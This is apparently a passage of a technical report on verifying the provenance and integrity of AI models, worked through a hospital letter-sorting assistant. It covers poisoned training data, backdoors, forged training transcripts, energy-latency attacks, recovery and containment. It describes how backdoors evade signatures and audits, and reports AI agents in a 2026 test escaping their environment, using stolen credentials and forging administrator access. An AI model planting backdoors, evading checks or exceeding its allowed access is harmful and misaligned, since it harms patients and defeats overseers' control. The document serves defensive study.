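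But the supplier writes the inventory. An auditor can confirm that each listed file matches its listed hash, but not that the list is complete. If a developer trained on 41 datasets and listed 40, all 40 entries would pass.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can provide evidence about the program they are running. The processor hashes the program when it starts and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider who trusts the manufacturer can check this signature from anywhere, a procedure called remote attestation. If the training program also hashes its inputs and outputs and adds these hashes to the signed report, the report links the program to the data it read and the weights it produced, which separate hashes do not do.

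The report is only as reliable as the chip. Researchers with physical access to a server have extracted attestation keys from some processors, and a developer has physical access to its own servers. Training a large model also takes thousands of chips, so the evidence has to cover all of them and the data that passes between them. A hash identifies a program but doesn't show whether it contains malicious code, so somebody still has to read the code.

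### Proofs that these weights came from this data

An outsider could also check a developer's claim by repeating the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the idea of a proof of training data, a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. The developer hands over a transcript containing the training data in order, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. Each stretch between two checkpoints should satisfy:

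*W*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *T*(*W*<sub>*t*</sub>, *D*<sub>*t*</sub>, *r*<sub>*t*</sub>)

*W*<sub>*t*</sub> is the checkpoint at the start of the stretch, *D*<sub>*t*</sub> is the data used in it, *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the random choices and *T* is the training program. The verifier starts from *W*<sub>*t*</sub>, runs the program and compares the result with the next recorded checkpoint.

The random choices need checking too, because a dishonest developer could try many orderings of the data and keep one that pushes the model in the direction the developer wants. Choi and colleagues therefore have the developer commit to its source of randomness in advance. They also use a check that takes less computation and requires no retraining. A model tends to do unusually well on text it was just trained on, and this advantage then fades. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data that supposedly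 came just before it, the developer probably did not train on that data at that point.

Repeating the whole training run would take about as much computing as the original, so a verifier would normally repeat only a sample. If a developer tampered with one of 1,000 segments of the run and the verifier repeats ten at random, the chance of including the tampered one is 1%. A 95% chance would require repeating 950. Sampling therefore works much better against a developer who lied about half its data than against one who added a small amount of poisoned data.

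The less demanding check also has trouble with small additions, because it confirms that the declared data was present but reveals little about what else was there. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues totaled about 420,000 tokens. If the training data for their largest model were divided into 1,000 equal stretches, each would contain 260 million tokens, so the poison would make up only 0.16% of a stretch even if the attacker put all of it there.

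Transcripts can also be fabricated. In proof of learning, an earlier scheme, a model's owner presents checkpoints as evidence that they trained it. Fang and colleagues (2023), several of whom had helped invent the scheme, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a cheat could produce a passing record with a fraction of the resources earlier forgeries required. They concluded that a provably robust version would require a better theoretical understanding of how training works. Choi and colleagues reported that their checks caught all the attacks then known against proof of learning. This result is encouraging, but proof of learning was once supported by the same kind of evidence.

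### Why training doesn't repeat exactly

These comparisons are harder because the same program and data often give different weights. This happens because computers round numbers, and rounding makes the order of addition matter. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

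AI chips keep more digits than this, but they add up thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and which part of the calculation finishes first. The resulting rounding differences are tiny at first, but they carry into each later step of training, so two honest runs can end with noticeably different weights, and therefore hashes that don't match.

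The verifier therefore has to accept any result that is close enough. Suppose honest repetitions of one stretch of training differ by up to 0.01 on some measure of distance, and she accepts anything within 0.02 to be safe. A dishonest developer can then shift each checkpoint by a little less than 0.02 and pass. These shifts can add up because every repetition starts from the developer's own recorded checkpoint. In principle, 1,000 shifts in the same direction could move the model by almost 20, though later training might undo some of that. Shorter stretches allow a tighter tolerance but require more checkpoints, and storing 1,000 checkpoints of a 140-gigabyte model takes at least 140 terabytes.

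Removing the randomness is a better solution where practical. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer compute at higher precision than necessary, round the results, and record the rounding decisions that could have gone either way. A verifier with a different type of chip then obtained exactly the same weights. The demonstration used models of up to 117 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the largest model that Souly and colleagues tested.

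The hospital is in a better position than the developer because its fine-tuning might take an afternoon on one machine. An auditor could repeat the entire run instead of sampling it. If the auditor used the same type of machine and settings that fix the order of addition, the tolerance could be zero.

### From download to deployment

Suppose the hospital uses all these methods. When it downloads the base model, it checks the developer's signature, which would fail if somebody had replaced the weights on the download site or during the download. It exports its old referral letters, with the correct department for each, into a fine-tuning file and signs the file's hash. If somebody changes a department after that, the hospital's signature check fails before training starts.

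The developer has no reference hash for the fine-tuned weights, so the hospital has to create one. It does this by signing the new model as soon as training ends, together with a record of the base model, letters and program used to make it. The server checks this signature every time it loads the model.

Suppose an intruder deletes the line "Treat any letter that mentions chest pain as urgent" from the system prompt. A signature on the weights alone still verifies, because the weights have not changed. The hospital would catch the change only if the prompt were among the signed files, or if somebody reviewed a log of changes to it.

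| Check | Replaced weights | Altered fine-tuning file | Changed system prompt | Poisoned web page in the base model's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's signature on the base model | Caught, if the swap came after signing | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Hospital's signature on the fine-tuning file | Missed | Caught, if the change came after signing | Missed | Missed |
| Hospital's signature on the finished assistant | Caught, if the swap came after signing | Missed | Caught, if the signature covers the prompt | Missed |
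| Attested server | Caught, if the report covers the weights | Missed | Caught, if the report covers the prompt | Missed |
| Repeating the fine-tuning | Caught, if the new weights don't match | Caught, if the auditor uses an untouched copy of the letters | Missed | Missed |

No single check covers the whole path, and each can only detect changes made after a certain point. If an engineer alters the letters before the hospital signs them, the signature on the altered file will still be valid. A check at loading also won't detect an intruder who changes the weights in the server's memory an hour later.

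### A valid signature on a poisoned model

The last column of the table shows the main weakness of judging integrity by history. Suppose the developer of the base model unknowingly collects a poisoned page. The page's hash and address are recorded in the list and the inventory, and the attested hardware confirms that the approved program trained on the approved data. A verifier who repeats the entire run gets identical weights, including the backdoor, and the developer's signature on the model is valid.

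Each of these checks compares the model with an accurate record, so all of them have worked correctly. Someone would still have to recognize that the page is poisoned or find the backdoor in the finished model, and both are hard.

Records narrow the search for the cause of a fault. If the hospital discovers that a certain phrase makes the model put urgent letters in the routine pile, and the hospital's signatures all verify, the cause is probably in the base model or in letters that were already wrong when the hospital signed them. Without records, the hospital might spend weeks interviewing its own staff.

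### What the 2025 guidance recommends

Much of this record-keeping appears in the guidance the NSA published in May 2025 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its recommendations are for organizations that use AI systems, especially those with sensitive or critical data.

The agencies recommend that organizations hash data to detect changes during storage and transmission, and sign the original version of each dataset. Whoever later revises the data should sign the revision personally. The agencies also want signatures on data used for fine-tuning and for training on human feedback, which would cover the hospital's letters. Signed records of changes should go into an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but not remove them. If the database of training data fails its certificate check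 at the start of a training run, the organization should abort the run and audit the database.

An append-only record conflicts with the need to delete data. The agencies accept that an organization may have to remove material that is no longer relevant. The hospital might have to delete a patient's letter for privacy reasons. It could keep the letter's hash in the ledger to show that the letter once existed, but nobody could then check what the letter had contained.

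When an organization downloads a base model, the agencies want the developer to give assurances about its data and sources, and to certify that the training data contained no "known compromised data". They advise caution with models that lack such assurances. Developers can certify this only because of the word "known", since none can vouch for a billion documents it has not read. A developer could therefore still honestly certify a model with a backdoor from a compromised page that nobody had yet identified. The hospital would usefully learn that the developer had checked its data against past incidents, but the certificate would offer little protection against a new attack.

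The agencies are clearer about this limit when they discuss content credentials, which are signed records of who made a picture or other media file and how it was edited. The guidance quotes a warning that such records alone can't show whether the content is true.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment's controls and broke into parts of Hugging Face, whose website distributes models and datasets from many developers. Anyone who downloaded a model from the site that month had reason to ask whether it was still the one its developer had uploaded.

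In its first answer, the *Security incident disclosure* of July 16, 2026, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications it hosts for users). It was more confident about its own software packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run), which it described as "verified clean".

The difference in wording matters because the evidence about the models was indirect. The company said it used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and separate real damage from decoys. It did not mention comparing the hosted models with earlier hashes or developers' signatures, though it may have done so. A log analysis can support the conclusion that nobody altered a model, but only for actions the log contains. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), likewise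 covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover".

According to OpenAI's technical report, the intruding agents used 14 users' credentials to write files to public dataset repositories, including parts of private archives they had taken. They also changed a private repository of Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached a release. These facts are still compatible with the company's statement if "tampering" means altering content that other people relied on, since adding a file to a repository need not change the existing ones. A user whose program loads every file in a repository might want a broader definition, because an added file could affect that program.

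Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents read content from five customer datasets and obtained write permissions, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorized software changes that had shipped. Dubach points out that the absence of a bad release doesn't mean the agents lacked the access to make one.

The public evidence suggests that the hosted models were unaffected, but outsiders have to trust most of it without being able to check. Signatures would have reduced the need for that trust. If a developer had signed its model with a key kept away from Hugging Face, the hospital could have checked its download within minutes, regardless of what had happened on the site. An intruder with a stolen user credential could have uploaded a file that the platform treated as authorized, but the file would have lacked a valid signature.

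The same incident also shows why the key has to be kept elsewhere. On OpenAI's network, the agents obtained a signing key from an internal service that stored software packages, and used it to forge administrator credentials that the service accepted. They also put their own container image in the service's cache under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had run it. A program can detect such a swap if it compares the image with an expected hash, but not if it fetches software by name alone.

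### When insiders write the records

The people who keep the records may be the ones who tampered with the model. An engineer who wants to plant a backdoor in the hospital's assistant could alter the letters, sign the altered file with his own key, and describe the change as a correction of old mistakes. Outsiders would see a complete and properly signed history.

The usual reply begins with the ledger. Each entry can include the hash of the entry before it:

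*h*<sub>*n*</sub> = hash(entry *n*, *h*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

If the engineer later changes entry 40 of 1,000, its hash changes, and so do all 960 that follow. This stops him only if somebody else knows what the last hash should be. If he controls the entire ledger, he can recompute all 961 hashes in well under a second. The hospital should therefore send the latest hash every day to an outside party, such as an auditor or a public log. NSA describes the aim as ensuring that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data".

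An outside log prevents people from changing past entries, but it doesn't prevent them from making false ones. Requiring several people to approve each entry addresses that problem more directly. If one employee in 100 would agree to falsify a record, a randomly chosen pair would both agree about once in 10,000 times. This assumes that they decide independently, which they don't if the chief executive can give orders to both of them. At least one approver should therefore answer to somebody else, such as an outside auditor. Approvers also have to read what they sign, because a colleague who approves 3,000 corrected letters without opening any of them adds very little protection.

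A second record that the engineer does not control also helps. The clinics keep copies of the letters they sent, and the appointment system records which department eventually saw each patient. An auditor could compare these with the fine-tuning file. Some differences would be innocent, because doctors sometimes redirect patients, but 200 changes that all involve letters from one clinic would be hard to explain as corrections. The hospital can make this comparison because it has records of real patients' visits, whereas the developer of the base model has no second record for most of the web pages it collected.

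## Can a compromised model degrade gracefully and recover?

Suppose the auditor finds the 200 false corrections, and the hospital learns that its assistant has favored one clinic for months. The hospital must keep sorting letters while it repairs the model. Recovery plans for ordinary computer systems usually assume that somebody will notice the failure, that people can contain the damage, and that a good earlier state exists. How well these assumptions hold for an AI model depends on what has gone wrong.

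| Assumption | Outage | Attack that exhausts computing capacity | Hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | Yes: letters stop reaching the departments | Usually: answers slow down, even if they stay correct | Perhaps never: nearly every letter goes to the right place |
| People can contain the damage | Yes: staff take over the letters | Yes, if something outside the model limits the work per letter | Only if something outside the model checks its decisions |
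| A good earlier state exists | Yes: the weights on disk have not changed | Yes, unless the attacker changed the weights | Not if the backdoor came with the base model |

After a power cut, the hospital can restart the server with the same weights and expect the same accuracy as the day before. A backdoor can break all three assumptions at once. In 2021, Eigner and colleagues called testing black-box systems for backdoors "virtually impossible", which leaves military buyers to trust their vendors. Scanners have improved since then, but a hospital that scans its model still can't be sure of finding a backdoor.

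### Requests that exhaust computing capacity

An energy-latency attack makes a model do much more computing than a request normally needs. The model then answers slowly, uses more electricity, or has less capacity left for other users. A conventional denial-of-service attack usually floods a server with traffic, but Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, point out that a single request of ordinary size can cause a disproportionate amount of work, so limiting the number of requests may not help. Because the answers can stay correct, a manager who tracks only the model's accuracy would miss the attack, though it would probably show up in response times.

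Reasoning models are especially exposed because they write out intermediate steps before answering, and the length of this text depends on the request. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens that ten models produced for ordinary questions and for short prompts that prolonged their reasoning. The table gives the averages for the three commercial models and for all ten.

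| Model | Short factual questions | Competition mathematics | Attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| All ten models | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

Across all ten models, the attack prompts produced 16 times as many tokens as the factual questions, but only 1.6 times as many as the mathematics questions. An attacker can therefore look much like a customer with hard problems. On one model, detectors that checked both the prompt and the response caught only 1.6% of the attacks.

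Liu and colleagues also simulated a shared service in which 10% of the requests were hostile. Those requests took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the service could handle. If *p* is the hostile share of requests and a hostile request needs *k* times as much computing as an ordinary one, the hostile share of computing is:

*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10%, a share of 64.3% means *k* is about 16. Real services may hold up better than the simulation. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) reports that most attacks that lengthen a model's output work poorly in production environments, although the paper's own attack, which targets the software that schedules requests, partly avoids this problem.

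A limit on the work per request helps even if nobody recognizes the attack. If the hospital's server stopped processing a letter once it had used three times the normal amount of computing, *k* could not exceed 3, and hostile letters making up 10% of the mail could take at most 25% of the capacity. Staff could sort the unfinished letters by hand. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) recommends a similar combination of cutoffs and a switch to simpler processing.

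Such a limit can contain even a model that somebody has tampered with. Gu and colleagues describe an experiment in which changing one to four bits of the weights made language models keep generating text until something outside the model stopped them, and an external token limit still worked. The hospital would have to restore the original weights to recover fully, but it could keep the damage within a known bound in the meantime.

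Restricting a service during an attack also affects honest users. In another experiment that Gu and colleagues describe, attackers overloaded a service that passed difficult images to a larger model. Limiting all requests from unverified users cut the 99th-percentile response time for ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But it also raised the share of legitimate unverified requests that the system rejected from 2.8% to 52.1%.

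A slower model also doesn't necessarily make the whole service late. If the model normally accounts for a fraction *f* of the total time and an attack makes it *A* times slower, Gu and colleagues give the slowdown of the whole process as:

1 + *f*(*A* − 1)

Suppose a letter normally takes ten minutes to reach a department, and the model needs one of those minutes. An attack that makes the model 20 times slower lengthens the process to 29 minutes. If the model normally needed five of the ten minutes, the same attack would lengthen it to 105 minutes. A hospital that wants urgent letters delivered within an hour would meet that limit in the first case but not the second. This calculation leaves out queues, which can add further delay if slow letters hold up the ones behind them.

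### Nine months before anyone notices

With a backdoor, most of the harm depends on how long it stays hidden. Take the earlier example, in which one letter in 10,000 contains the trigger and the backdoor misroutes 94% of those letters. If nobody notices for 270 days, the number of misrouted letters is:

2,000 × 0.0001 × 0.94 × 270 ≈ 51

Each further day of repair adds only about 0.19 letters, so repairing the model in one day instead of ten saves fewer than two patients from a wrong decision. Discovering the backdoor in half the time saves about 25. In an outage, by contrast, most of the harm comes from the time needed for repairs, because staff notice the problem within minutes.

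Occasional checks may not reveal the backdoor much sooner. Suppose it sends letters to the routine pile and a nurse reads one routine letter in ten. In 270 days she would see about five of the 51 misrouted letters, scattered among hundreds of ordinary mistakes. She could correct all five without suspecting a common cause.

Repairing the model also doesn't help patients who are still waiting because of an earlier decision. The assistant sorted 540,000 letters in those 270 days. If the hospital kept them and knows the trigger phrase, a search will take seconds to find the 54 letters that contain it. If it knows only that a backdoor exists, staff would have to reread all the letters, which would take 9,000 hours at one minute each.

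### What can the hospital go back to?

The hospital has several ways to recover, and most of them require information or preparation that it may not have.

| Remedy | What it needs | Cost to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier checkpoint | A version from before the tampering | Loss of later improvements |
| Retrain | Training data without the poison | An afternoon for the fine-tuning; only the developer can retrain the base model |
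| Unlearn the poisoned examples | A list of those examples, or a reliable way to find them | Possible loss of accuracy |
| Change supplier | Another model that does not share the fault | New fine-tuning and new tests |
| Return to human work | Enough trained staff | About 67 hours of sorting a day |

Restoring a checkpoint works if somebody altered the hospital's own model and the hospital still has a version from before the change. Keeping backups for 90 days would be adequate for a damaged disk but is useless against a backdoor that has been there for 270 days, because every remaining copy contains it. Keeping one signed copy of each released version would solve this cheaply. It wouldn't help if the base model was trained on a poisoned web page, because then the hospital has never had a clean version.

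Retraining without the poisoned data is the most dependable remedy if the defender can identify all of it. *MUBox* (2025) uses retraining as the standard of comparison in tests on a small image classifier. After retraining, the classifier still gave the attacker's label to about 10% of the images with the trigger, but 10% of the test images belonged in that category anyway, so the backdoor had stopped working.

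Machine unlearning adjusts the weights to remove the influence of particular training examples, aiming for the same result with less computing. The *MUBox* tests assume that the model's owner has already identified the poisoned data, which would be the hardest step for the hospital. Even with that information, the results varied with the type of attack and its setting. One method stopped preserving the model's accuracy when the number of examples to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

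*Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", describes similar results from a 2025 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues. In that study, unlearning methods often failed to remove the behavior even when they were given only poisoned examples to unlearn. A poisoned example may teach a model something that the example doesn't state, so the model can stop reproducing the example and still respond to the trigger.

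*DUP* (2025) reports more hopeful results with a method that looks for poisoned examples and then trains the model to lose the backdoor. The method reportedly removed backdoors from several language models while preserving their ordinary performance, even when the attacker adapted to the defense. However, the developers ran these tests themselves, and the method depends on its detector recognizing the poisoned examples.

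Further fine-tuning may also work, although some backdoors have survived safety training. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), training on harmless data removed backdoors that made models output a fixed security key. But the test counted an attack as failed if the model got even one character of the key wrong. The backdoor in the hospital's assistant only has to make it choose the wrong pile, so it could probably survive much more damage.

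If the hospital doesn't know the trigger, it can't easily tell whether any of these repairs worked. It can count the errors on ordinary letters, but the backdoor barely affected those even before the repairs. If it does know the trigger, it can test for the backdoor directly, though the attacker may have planted a second trigger.

### Why backup models fail together

The hospital could keep a second model ready and switch to it when the first one fails. If each model fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail at once:

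0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time

That is less than an hour a year. If half of each model's failures instead come from a shared cause, such as a base model or data center that both depend on, that cause disables both models 0.5% of the time. The remaining failures rarely coincide, so the hospital has no working model for about 44 hours a year, roughly 50 times as long.

A backdoor in a shared base model could make the overlap nearly complete. If the hospital fine-tuned both assistants from the same poisoned weights, both may misroute the same letters, and a manager who compared their decisions might take the agreement as evidence that both were right.

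Choosing models from different companies should reduce the overlap, but evidence on ordinary errors suggests that some will remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models in general. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

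Adding more models can even make the result worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models. The vote got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the wrong models usually agreed on the same wrong answer and could outvote the correct one. The hospital might do better to send a person the letters on which its models disagree.

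The overlap varies widely with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 other tasks, while several other models averaged 0.90 with one another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the average correlation across models from six companies was 0.43 on 41 questions, and 0.21 when the answers were scored differently.

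Part of the correlation may arise because some questions are harder than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that two models which both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if nothing else connects them. This matters to a researcher who wants to know whether models have become too similar, but it matters less to the hospital, which needs a backup that works on the letters the first model gets wrong, whatever the cause of the errors.

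A different model is still better than another copy of the same one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. On the main set of questions, the correlation between errors was about 0.91 for two attempts by the same model and 0.59 for two different models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which combining models improved reliability by less than half of what independence would predict. It also warns that coming from different vendors is weak evidence that models are independent, because vendors train on overlapping public data.

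These studies measured ordinary mistakes, not backdoors. A trigger planted in one company's private training data would be unlikely to work on another company's model. But a poisoned public page could end up in both companies' training data, so the hospital can't rule out a shared backdoor just because it has two suppliers.

### Outages and withdrawals in 2026

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Outages are common, but Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. If each service were down 1% of the time and the failures were independent, all three would be down together for about 32 seconds a year.

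The companies gave different explanations, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, and OpenAI blamed a routing error that it fixed in about half an hour. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing center and apologized to affected "compute partners". Some of its services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. No common cause has been publicly confirmed, so the timing of the outages may have been a coincidence. But a customer who used two of these services as backups for each other would still have lost both that morning.

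A supplier can also withdraw a model that is working normally. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access on July 1.

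Fortune (2026) reported that the government had cited security concerns. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. If that report prompted the order, authorized users lost access because of a weakness in the model's behavior. They were without it for 19 days, during which the hospital would have received 38,000 letters.

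Hospitals that download a model's weights are better protected if the developer withdraws the model, because the developer can't switch off their copies. But they are worse off if the model has a backdoor, because each hospital has to hear about the problem, get a new version and repeat the fine-tuning. A developer that hosts its own model can replace it for all its customers at once.

Fable 5 returned with a fallback rule. When a new safety filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The user gets a less capable service instead of none, much as graceful degradation requires. Anthropic expected the filter to block some harmless programming requests too, which would also go to the older model.

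### Containing a model that nobody can clean

A hospital that can't remove a backdoor, or can't tell whether its model has one, may still be able to limit the backdoor's effects. Suppose a letter in the routine pile normally waits 30 days for a doctor to read it. The 51 misrouted letters would then be delayed by up to 1,530 days in total. If a nurse reads every routine letter within two days and can move it to the urgent pile, the total delay is at most 102 days. The nurse's check makes the sorting process much more resilient even though the model is just as compromised, so on this view resilience is a property of the system rather than the model.

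As calculated earlier, reading all 1,500 routine letters takes 25 hours of nursing time a day. It takes less time to have an ordinary program look for phrases such as "chest pain" and send any letter containing one to a nurse, regardless of what the assistant decides. Suppose the program selects 200 letters a day, including 80% of the urgent letters that the backdoor would misroute. A nurse could read those 200 in less than three and a half hours, but about ten of the 51 misrouted letters would still not reach a nurse. Poisoning the base model does not change which letters the program misses.

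Limited permissions can prevent damage that a later check can't undo. If the assistant can only propose a department and an urgency, a backdoor can't make it delete letters or email them to a stranger. The hospital has to enforce these limits in the software around the model, because an instruction in the prompt relies on the compromised model to follow it. Damage becomes much harder to contain if the hospital later lets the assistant book appointments and write to patients, since a backdoor could misuse each new permission. Requiring a person to approve every message would restore some control, but only if that person reads the messages.

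Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who can trigger a fallback at will can deny people the normal service. If the hospital switched to manual sorting whenever the assistant behaved oddly, someone could send a few odd letters every morning and keep the clerks busy all day. The hospital could reduce this risk by diverting only the suspicious letters and having a manager decide whether to switch off the assistant.
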